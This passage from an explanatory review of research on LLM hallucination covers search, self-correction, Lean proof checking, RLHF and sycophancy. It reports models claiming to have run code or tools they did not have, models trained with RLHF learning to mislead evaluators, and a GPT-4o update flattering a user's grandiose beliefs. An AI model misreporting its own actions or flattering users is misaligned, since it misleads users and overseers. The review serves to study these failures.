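| Wrong answers due to faulty reasoning | 16% | 47% |
| Wrong answers due to a useless search | Not applicable | 23% |
| Answers marked wrong only because the wording differed | 28% | 29% |
| Right answers that relied on hallucination | 14% | 6% |

Combining these shares with the overall scores gives rough estimates of each type of error. With search, wrong answers caused by hallucination fell from about 40 per 100 questions to around zero, but those caused by faulty reasoning rose from about 11 to 34, and useless searches caused another 17. Some of the new reasoning errors were loops, where the model repeated the same thoughts and actions. Yao and colleagues also blamed the fixed alternation of thought and action for limiting how the model could reason. The sample had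 only 50 wrong answers, so a count of zero is consistent with hallucination causing up to about 6% of all wrong answers.

The best results came from combining the two methods. In one version, the model answered each question 21 times without searching and searched only if no answer won at least half the votes. On Fever, a fact-checking test, this version scored 64.6%, compared with 60.4% for voting alone and 60.9% for ReAct alone. Disagreement among a model's answers is therefore a useful sign that it needs a tool, though the gain was small.

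A later critique, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), disputes the value of ReAct's thoughts. In AlfWorld, a text game about household tasks, it traces ReAct's success to worked examples that closely resembled the test tasks. Even replacing words with synonyms could affect performance. These findings weaken the claim that mixing thought and action improves planning. They are less relevant to the fall in hallucination on HotpotQA, which is more simply explained by the model's ability to read the relevant facts on Wikipedia.

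### Correction with and without outside feedback

A model can also answer first and check afterwards. It would need no outside help if it could find its own mistakes by rereading. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by asking models to review their answers and try again, for up to two rounds. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) had models check their answers with Google or a code interpreter, then repeated the procedure without the tool's feedback.

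| Study, model and test | First answer | After review without outside feedback | After review with outside feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, GPT-4, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% (answer key) |
| Huang, GPT-3.5, common sense (CommonSenseQA) | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% (answer key) |
| Gou, ChatGPT, HotpotQA | 32.7% | 33.1% | 40.3% (Google) |
| Gou, ChatGPT, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 72.5% | 77.0% | 78.2% (interpreter) |

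Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their reasoning was correct. On the mathematics test, GPT-3.5 was more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. On the multiple-choice common-sense test, the wrong options often looked relevant, so asking the model to reconsider could push it towards one of them. Checking against the answer key kept right answers from being changed, because the review stopped as soon as an answer was right. This feedback is unrealistic because anyone who has the key doesn't need the model.

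Huang and colleagues found that a debate in which several copies of a model criticised one another scored 83.0% on school mathematics using nine responses, while a simple majority vote among nine independent responses scored 88.2%. They also found that some reported gains from self-correction came from a poor first prompt. In one writing task, moving the full instructions into the first prompt raised the initial score from 53.0% to 81.8%, and self-correction then lowered it to 75.1%.

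The results from Gou and colleagues are more mixed. Almost all of the improvement on HotpotQA came from Google, which could supply facts that ChatGPT lacked. On school mathematics, where ChatGPT wrote a short program to solve each problem, most of the improvement came without the interpreter's feedback. An interpreter can show that a program crashed or returned a strange number, but a program that solves the wrong problem may run without errors. However, an older model, text-davinci-003, fell from 70.1% to 68.3% on the same test without the feedback and rose to 72.2% with it.

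The two papers largely agree, despite their titles. Review helped most reliably when it brought in information the model didn't have, and less when the feedback contained little detail about the actual mistake. Models have improved so much since 2023 that the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The strongest recent evidence about outside checking comes from research mathematics, where the feedback can be close to conclusive.

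### Proof checking

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. A model can propose any number of bad proofs, and the kernel will reject them however persuasive they look to a person. New proofs can build on Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already checked.

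Translating a proof into Lean used to take people a lot of work. AI has now made it practical enough that *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) offers instructions for any mathematician who subscribes to a leading model and wants to check a paper. *FLT* (Xena, 2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model finished translating a full proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. The theorem was the last of 100 on a list that had been a benchmark for such work for 20 years. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes a model that found new results on ten research problems and then wrote a Lean version of each argument.

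Errors can get through without a full check, as a later release shows. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 problems. The company withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some to repair proofs. The mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that more errors would probably turn up.

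Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. This is very weak statistical evidence for Lean, because all three withdrawals came from a single error, and if errors occurred at random, the chance of one being in a manuscript without code would be about 55%. A better argument is that Lean's kernel would have rejected the invalid step, so a complete Lean proof of the faulty result could not have relied on it.

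However, the code has to prove the right theorem. TheHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the mathematics forum Mathstodon, quotes Xena's finding that for about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code matches only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI had supplied the code to accompany the papers and had not claimed that it proved their main theorems. Xena recommends further tests before anyone relies on Lean code written by AI, and notes that nobody had yet applied them systematically to OpenAI's release. Lean has also had a bug that affected the soundness of its kernel. Even so, checking a theorem's statement and definitions is much easier than checking every step of its proof.

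### Invented tool use

These benefits depend on the model using the tool. A model can choose the wrong tool, make up an input, misreport a result or write that it ran a program when it did not. Inventing a program run can be worse than giving an ordinary wrong answer, because people have good reason to trust a computed figure more than a remembered one.

*Investigating truthfulness in a prerelease o3 model* (Chowdhury et al., 2025), by the AI research laboratory Transluce, examines an early version of o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It reports that the model often claimed to have taken actions it had not, such as running Python code when it had no tool for doing so, and tended to defend these claims when users questioned them.

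OpenAI had seen something similar in an earlier model, o1-preview. The Verge's *OpenAI’s new model is better at reasoning and, occasionally, deceiving* recounts how the company's researchers asked it for a brownie recipe with online references. The model wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't open web addresses, which made the request impossible, but it went ahead without telling the user. This differs from inventing a reference from memory, because the model had recognized in its reasoning what stood in the way.

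Researchers disagree about whether to call this lying. Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini for the exact result of a piece of code and told it to carry out every step. They argue that the written reasoning of such models often reveals intentional deception when they can't do what was asked. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* is more cautious. AI Digest ran 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each and saw many self-serving falsehoods, but found no case in which a model's reasoning expressed an intention to lie and the model then did so. The o1-preview example shows that the model knew the tool was missing, but not that it planned to hide this.

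Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, measured how often models invent tool use and whether training them to reason makes them do so more often. They wrote requests that each required one of 296 tools, then withheld the required tool. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The correct response was to admit that the necessary tool was missing. A second language model checked each response for invented tools or misuse of the one supplied.

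Most of their experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained it on tasks that required tools, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The task score in the table measures how well each version used tools that were available.

| Version of the model | Invention or misuse with no tool | Invention or misuse with an irrelevant tool | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
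| Original | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to use tools without reasoning first | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then use tools | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| Reasoning version, told to use only the tools provided | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Reasoning version, then trained to admit a missing tool | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Training the model to reason and use tools doubled its task score but made it invent tool use in nine out of ten cases. Training on mathematics problems that involved no tools also raised both rates, so the model's familiarity with tools can be only part of the problem. Its score on one test of basic instruction-following fell only from 62.4 to 59.8, so it had not simply stopped following instructions.

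Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step is most closely associated with the increase. The table supports this conclusion, since the two training methods differed only in whether the model had to reason first. But the model trained to reason also learned to use tools much better, so its greater tendency to use them may partly reflect more successful training. The rates may also be higher than in ordinary use. In the test with no tools, many requests named a tool and told the model to use it, which could encourage the model to behave as if the tool existed.

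Results for Qwen3, a newer family of models that lets users turn reasoning on or off, suggest that the rate of invented tool use varies widely. With no tools available, turning reasoning on raised the rate from 4.1% to 5.4% in the version with 8 billion parameters, and from 5.1% to 8.8% in the version with 32 billion. The first increase is about four more responses out of 296 and could be chance. Both versions did far better on this test than Qwen2.5-7B, with or without reasoning. But when given an irrelevant tool and allowed to reason, the smaller version failed 56.8% of the time and the larger one 50.7%. Reasoning is therefore a risk factor, but other differences between models matter at least as much. These are all fairly small open models, and the rates may not carry over to the leading systems of late 2026.

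### Logged calls and training to admit failure

Software outside the model can expose the most obvious cases of invented tool use. The program that runs a model's tool calls can log each one with its input and result. If an answer includes a claim that the model ran a test, but the log contains no such call, the claim is false. The system can check for this automatically or show the log to the user. It can also reject calls to tools that don't exist, much as GopherCite's software prevented invented quotations.

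A log cannot show that a tool call made sense. If Toolformer divides 85 patients by 23 percent, the log will contain a real calculation with a useless result. A model can also misreport a correct output. Software can easily check a single number in an answer against the logged result, but checking a summary of a thousand lines of output takes more judgement.

Developers can also train models to report when they lack a tool. Yin and colleagues tried this with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. When the tool was missing, the better response stated this, and the worse one invented the tool and its output. The researchers also included cases where the tool was available and the better response used it, since the model might otherwise have learned to refuse everything.

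In tests with no tools available, this training reversed about 62% of the increase in invented tool use that the earlier training had caused, but it also erased nearly half of the model's gain in task score. Telling the model to use only the tools provided had almost no effect. The final version was more useful than the original model but still invented tool use more often. Two remedies tested on one small model are too little evidence to call this trade-off unavoidable, as Yin and colleagues do. Qwen3's much lower rates of invented tool use when no tool is available suggest that developers can do better.

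## The case for learning from people, and the worry that it rewards approval

A calculator or a proof checker works because there is a fixed standard of correctness, but much of what people want from a model has no such standard. No program can verify that an explanation suits a six-year-old or that advice is tactful, whereas people can judge both. But people may also reward an answer because it sounds right or agrees with them.

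### What the training text leaves out

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* gives an example of a model that had only learned to predict text. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 produced more requests of the same kind, starting with one to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This was a reasonable prediction, because a web page containing the first request might well continue that way.

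The training text contains plenty of information about what people want in general, but it doesn't indicate which of many plausible continuations would help the person typing. Developers have to get that information from people.

Training a model on people's ratings can teach it general habits, such as keeping to a length limit, but it can learn what a particular user means by an ambiguous question only from the conversation itself. A mistaken user may spoil one conversation, while a bias that many raters share can end up in everyone's answers.

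### How RLHF works

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, called labellers, and trained the model in three stages.

In the first stage, called supervised fine-tuning, labellers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers. The resulting model serves as a baseline for measuring what the later stages add.

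In the second stage, labellers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt x and an answer and returns a score r. Its loss on each comparison is:

−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

Here σ turns the difference between the two scores into the probability that the labeller would choose the first answer. Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The difference is 1.0, σ gives 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, σ would give 0.27 and the loss would be 1.31. Training lowers the loss by raising the scores of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

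This formula has no term for truth. If labellers choose a confident false answer over a hesitant true one, the loss falls when the reward model scores the false answer higher. The method therefore encourages true answers only as far as labellers recognise and prefer them.

In the third stage, the model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity it tries to maximise is, in essence:

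r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the supervised baseline gave to it. The second term is a penalty for drifting from that baseline, and β sets its strength. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised an answer's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. The ratio is 100, its natural logarithm is about 4.6, and the penalty is 0.46.

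The penalty is needed because the reward model has learned only from the kinds of answers that labellers compared. Without the penalty, the language model could drift towards strange answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. But the penalty does little about errors that affect ordinary answers. If the reward model slightly overrates flattery, for example, the language model can become more flattering without moving far from its original behaviour.

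Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in some of the original text-prediction training, because RLHF alone had lowered the model's scores on some standard language tests. OpenAI estimates that the procedure used less than 2% as much computation and data as the original training, and describes it as a way to unlock abilities that GPT-3 already had. The procedure can change how a model uses its knowledge, but it is a poor way to add many rare facts.

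### InstructGPT against its baselines

Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good behaviour. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The full InstructGPT beat the supervised baseline in 73% of comparisons. A separate group of labellers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. This is strong evidence that RLHF produces answers people like better.

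The accuracy results are less straightforward. OpenAI's figures combine models of several sizes and include the supervised baseline, which summaries of this research often omit.

| Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised baseline | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA score | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |
| Answers that add invented information | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Answers appropriate for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

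The second row covers tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information the user supplied. Ouyang and colleagues give InstructGPT's hallucination rate as 21%, against 41% for GPT-3, and present this as a halving. But training the model to imitate good answers had already reduced the rate to 7.8%, and the rate after reinforcement learning was at least twice as high. By contrast, on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, imitation didn't help and the later stages of training doubled the score.

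Learning from people reduced one kind of falsehood but increased another relative to the supervised baseline. One possible explanation for the increase is that labellers put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, and put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. Extra detail in a summary may look helpful to someone who doesn't compare it closely with the source.

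### Rules and evidence in one system

A single preference combines judgements of truth, tone, length and safety. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. They built Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that could search Google and had to follow 23 written rules, such as not giving financial advice and not claiming to have feelings.

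Raters gave feedback in two tasks. In the first, they chose the best of several replies. If a reply used a search result, they also saw the passage and judged whether it supported the reply. In the second, each rater received one rule and tried to get Sparrow to break it. Glaese and colleagues trained reward models on feedback from both tasks and combined their scores. When a user asked a question, Sparrow drafted four replies with search results and four without, and the reward models picked one.

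Raters who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual reply, raters found the reply plausible and supported 78% of the time, compared with 61% for a version of the underlying model that was only prompted to search. Because a supported reply can still be false, some of the researchers also fact-checked 100 conversations with Sparrow and 100 with a model that never searched. They rated 63% of Sparrow's answers as fully true, compared with 44% for the other model. These ratings are rough because the researchers who gave them had helped build the system.

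Training only on preferences made raters like the replies much more, but it also made the model break more rules. The researchers would have missed this harm if they had measured only approval. Adding the separate rule scores and the adversarial conversations reversed the increase in rule-breaking.

Sparrow, which combined rules with search, was no better than simpler versions at refusing to give medical advice. Glaese and colleagues suspect this was partly because Google often returned convincing support for such advice. Reinforcement learning also seems to have made the model less likely to abstain. On ambiguous questions about social groups, where the right answer was "I don't know", it gave more stereotyped answers after this training.

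### Asking the user

Ratings collected in advance can't resolve an ambiguity in a particular user's question. Suppose someone asks which sport has an event called the "America Open", and the database lists a French Open and a U.S. Open. A model that doesn't ask which event the user means may answer from the wrong row, or ignore the database and guess.

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *The Knowledge Alignment Problem*, developed a system called MixAlign for such cases. They use "knowledge alignment" to mean matching a question to stored facts, which is different from aligning a model with human values. MixAlign picks out the conditions in the question and tries to match each one to an entry in the database. If it can't find a confident match, it asks the user, for example, whether the event is the U.S. Open. It then removes the rows that don't fit the reply. If several rows remain, it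 asks about a detail that distinguishes them and is likely to be known by an ordinary person, such as the city. Finally, it answers from the question, the rows and the user's clarifications.

The test used 1,173 questions about tables. GPT-4 had removed some details from each question to imitate users who haven't seen the table. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was inconsistent with the rows and other text supplied to the model. The paper's summary reports that performance improved by up to 22.2% and hallucination fell by up to 27.1%, but these figures come from ideal clarifications that GPT-4 wrote after being given the correct answer, not from MixAlign's own questions.

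MixAlign's own results were more modest. The comparison system wrote clarifying questions without looking at the database. MixAlign's responses included the correct answer 8.1 to 11.7 percentage points more often than that system's, and contained hallucinations 9.0 to 11.8 points less often. When MixAlign needed help, it usually asked only one question. About 64% of the comparison system's questions repeated part of the user's original question. Retrieval therefore helped the model form its clarifying questions as well as its answers.

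Another language model played the user and had access to facts about the correct answer. Real people may not know the city, may misremember it or may lose patience. The results show that good clarifications can reduce hallucination, but not how often people would provide them.

Models can also perform worse when users give instructions over several turns. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal one piece at a time. Average performance on six kinds of task was 39% lower than when models received the whole instruction at once. The models often guessed missing details, attempted a full answer too early and then relied on that attempt in later turns. Asking about missing details before the first attempt could prevent some of these errors. Without such questions, a wrong early guess can affect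 more answers as the conversation gets longer.

### Whether people reward agreement

The case for human feedback assumes that people generally reward good answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, starting with the behaviour of five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. Assistants that could correctly attribute a poem to John Donne still discussed it as Sylvia Plath's when the user did.

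Sharma and colleagues tested whether human ratings encourage this behaviour by analysing 15,000 pairs of answers from data Anthropic had used to train assistants. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also raised that chance, and it conflicts with agreement only when the user is wrong.

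The researchers then tested that conflict with 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still won 45% of the time. Human judges, who couldn't look anything up, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. This was a severe test because the researchers had selected each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts. It shows that a very persuasive model could win approval for agreeing with a mistake, but gives little evidence of how often such answers occur.

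Evidence that RLHF itself increases sycophancy is mixed. Some forms increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. When Sharma and colleagues instead used the same reward model to choose the best of several answers, two forms of sycophancy decreased.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked more closely at when sycophancy arises during training. They tested three families of small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. On three sycophancy tests, the copies from the supervised stage already scored at least 92% as high as the copies from the next stage, which trained on human or AI preferences. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On one test of sycophancy in personal advice, for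 example, supervised training raised Tülu 3's score from 47.5% to 74.5%, and preference training then lowered it to 73.7%.

These results make it unlikely that preference training is the main direct source of sycophancy in these models. People's approval may still have contributed indirectly, because much of the supervised data came from larger models that had been through preference training, and the smaller models may have learned sycophancy by imitating them. Yang and colleagues also found that the preferred answers in the preference data were more sycophantic on average than the rejected ones, according to a measure based on the models' internal activity. The developers trained these models directly on pairs of answers, so the results may not apply to training with a separate reward model, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, or to much larger models.

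### Whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing

Besides flattering people, a model could earn approval by making wrong answers look correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether RLHF teaches models to do this. They trained small models on two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, a model wrote a program, which computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to test.

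| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | Evaluators' error rate after RLHF | Rise in wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 24.1 points |
| Questions, reward model built from general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 18.3 points |

The models barely improved at the tasks, but evaluators approved their work more often. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after RLHF. Wen and colleagues report that the question-answering models learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and that the programming model learned to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

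These numbers are now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and attributed much of the result to major bugs, which they say made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. When they corrected the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. The programming reward also gave full marks to any program that passed the two easiest tests, even if it failed all the others. The original study is therefore better evidence that a badly designed reward can produce convincing errors than that ordinary RLHF does.

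### Confidence after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also damage calibration. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) compared the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions. The average gap was less than one percentage point before the final training, which included RLHF, and about seven points afterwards.

Text prediction and reinforcement learning reward probabilities differently. Suppose a model can't tell whether an answer is right, but answers like it are right 70% of the time. In text prediction, the model minimizes its expected loss by assigning that answer a probability of 70%. In reinforcement learning, if that answer has the highest expected score, the model maximizes its reward by giving it every time, and only the penalty for drifting discourages this. Its probabilities then reflect which answer scores best more than how likely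 each answer is to be true.

This matters for systems that use a model's confidence to decide when to search or abstain, because an overconfident model will do both too rarely. But the result comes only from GPT-4 on one kind of question, so the size of the effect may be quite different in current models.

### The GPT-4o update and the models of 2026

The best-known failure of this kind happened in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later. In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert describes a user who told the model that they felt like both a god and a prophet. The model called this "incredibly powerful" and encouraged the idea. Lambert notes that the training run had looked good on OpenAI's own metrics.

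OpenAI later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. But the episode fits the worry well, since the model became more sycophantic after the company gave users' approval more weight.

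Newer models still tend to side with the user. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports tests of 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chatbots in September 2026. It counts the considerations each model offered for and against the choice a person was leaning towards. Every model offered more in favour and, on average, flattered people. There was no trend over time, which is somewhat better than an early result suggested. Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer (recounted in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026).

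A supportive answer isn't always a mistake, because the person may be leaning towards a sensible choice. Measurements of sycophancy also depend heavily on how researchers word their tests. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a finding that models changed 46% of their classifications when a user asked "are you sure?" It also cites a finding that phrasing the user's view as a question instead of an assertion substantially changes the result. The evidence supports the claim that sycophancy remains common, but not a single rate for it.

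### Helping people judge better

If people reward bad answers because they can't tell the answers are bad, giving raters more information should help. Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind did this with Sparrow by showing raters evidence alongside its answers. Raters then have to decide whether a passage supports a statement, which usually takes less knowledge than deciding whether the statement is true. But Glaese and colleagues found that raters often lacked the background to do this, and their method did not assess whether the sources were trustworthy. Showing evidence also helps only during training and evaluation, since ordinary users may never check a citation.

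Narrower questions also help raters agree. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.53 when Glaese and colleagues asked raters about specific harms and 0.37 when they asked whether a conversation was harmful in general.

Another approach is to hire experts. An experiment by Sharma and colleagues gives a rough idea of how far better judges could reduce sycophancy. They told a model to agree with the hardest misconceptions, then had a judge choose the best of 4,096 answers. The answer chosen by Claude 2's reward model was sycophantic for about 75% of these misconceptions, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. Real experts would fall short of this ideal, and they are expensive. Wen and colleagues used reading questions whose correct answers came from three to five people per question, working without a time limit.

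AI systems can also help raters, for instance by pointing out flaws in an answer. The early evidence that Glaese and colleagues cite is mixed. Saunders and colleagues found that model-written criticism helped people notice flaws in summaries, but Parrish and colleagues found that showing people explanations did not make their judgements more accurate. An assistant trained on human ratings may also inherit the raters' bias towards persuasive writing.

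An easier remedy is to change which answers the reward model favors. Sharma and colleagues added a short exchange to its input in which the user asked for truthful answers, and the reward model then chose less sycophantic ones. For factual claims, developers can rely less on people's opinions by computing the reward from retrieved evidence, although this works only when a search can find the evidence.

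## What causes hallucination, and which causes outside information can reach

Search, tools and human feedback help with different causes of hallucination, so their value depends on which causes matter most. In a simple test from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

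One explanation for hallucination is that the model lacks the relevant fact. Another is that training and testing reward guessing. A third is that a system that has only read text never learns what its words refer to, so it needs experience of the world more than it needs documents.

The earlier evidence on rare facts supports the first diagnosis. But a missing fact only explains why a model can't give the right answer, not why it gives a wrong one when it could abstain.

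### How true text can lead to false statements

The same researchers, most of whom worked at OpenAI, make the fullest case that rewarded guessing is a cause of hallucination. They revised it for *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Their argument first covers pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text, and then the training and testing that follow.

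False statements in the training text cause some errors. Kalai and colleagues exclude this cause by assuming that every training example is true. They divide all plausible outputs into a valid set, V, and a set of errors, E. They then compare generating valid outputs with an easier task, judging whether a given output is valid. In the judging task, half of the items are valid outputs, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can be used for this task because it assigns a probability to every output. An output is classified as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors.

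Their theorem links the two tasks:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own outputs that are errors, and err_iiv is the share of test items it misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). |V| is the number of valid outputs. δ measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to outputs above the threshold and those outputs' share of the training text. If errors greatly outnumber valid outputs and the model is well calibrated, its error rate must be at least about twice its misclassification rate.

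The factor of two comes from the test being split evenly between valid outputs and errors. The errors share their half equally, so each makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. If the model wrongly judges an error valid, it writes that error with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the error's share of the test. Valid outputs that the model wrongly rejects have half as much weight in the test as in the training text. The model gives each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they get very little. But a calibrated model must put about as much total probability below the threshold as the training text does, so the rest has to go to errors.

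For example, suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 possible errors, so the threshold is 1/364. No date passes it, so δ is zero and the model rejects every date, including the correct one. The correct date makes up half of the test, so the model's error rate on the test is 0.5. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the rate at which the model actually generates wrong birthdays, 364/365, is also 99.7%. Spelling, by contrast, follows patterns that a model can learn, so the model can classify spellings accurately and the bound allows it to make few mistakes.

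### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues derive a second lower bound on the error rate for facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. It is based on the singleton rate, the share of training examples that contain the only mention of a fact. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The reasoning goes back to an estimator devised by Alan Turing. If many items in a sample appear only once, there are probably many others that don't appear at all, and the share that appear once estimates how often the next item will be new. The model has no information about those new items, so it gets them wrong if it answers. The predicted errors are therefore on birthdays that never appeared, and the model may still get the once-mentioned ones right.

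The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, has some further terms:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With a singleton rate of 20%, perfect calibration and a million examples, the bound guarantees an error rate of only about 8%. With 100 million examples, it guarantees 18%. The familiar figure of 20% is therefore what the bound approaches when the training set is very large. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can come close to this limit, and they cite experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely corroborate the relationship.

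Scholarly references don't fit this account well. Most publications appear many times, on authors' web pages, in CVs and in other papers, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models often invent references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same text. This is a strong argument for letting models consult a catalogue, because the facts were in the training text but the model didn't retain them in a usable form.

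Other errors come from the way a model represents its input. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Models read text in tokens, which here might be D, EEP, SEE and K, so they don't receive individual letters directly. DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason at length, spelled the word out and counted correctly. It didn't need a document to do this, though a short program would also have worked.

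### Whether hallucination is inevitable

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) use a different argument to reach a stronger conclusion, that every model must hallucinate. They treat the truth as a function that gives the correct output for every possible input, and they count a model as hallucinating if its output ever differs from that function's. Their proof uses a method called diagonalisation. They list all the models that a computer could run, then define the truth so that it differs from the first model's output on the first input, from the second model's output on the second input, and so on, which makes every model on the list wrong on at least one input.

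The proof is valid, but it does little to explain why a model gets Kalai's birthday wrong. It relies on a truth function constructed so that the models fail, so it doesn't show how often they will be wrong about questions people ask. The definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination, because it differs from the correct output.

Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable "only for base models", meaning models that have only been pretrained. Their counterexample is a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. The program isn't very useful, but it never hallucinates, because it answers only what it can look up or compute and otherwise outputs "I don't know".

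Their theorem allows for such a program because of δ. Suppose that the training text gives a person's birthday 90% of the time and says "I don't know" the other 10%, while a model always says "I don't know". Only that reply is above the threshold. The model gives it a probability of 100% and the training text gives it 10%, so δ, the difference, is 0.9. The model misjudges 45% of the test items because it rejects the true date. The bound is then 2 × 0.45 − 2/364 − 0.9, which is slightly below zero, so the theorem doesn't imply that the model makes any errors. The model avoids them because it doesn't imitate its training text.

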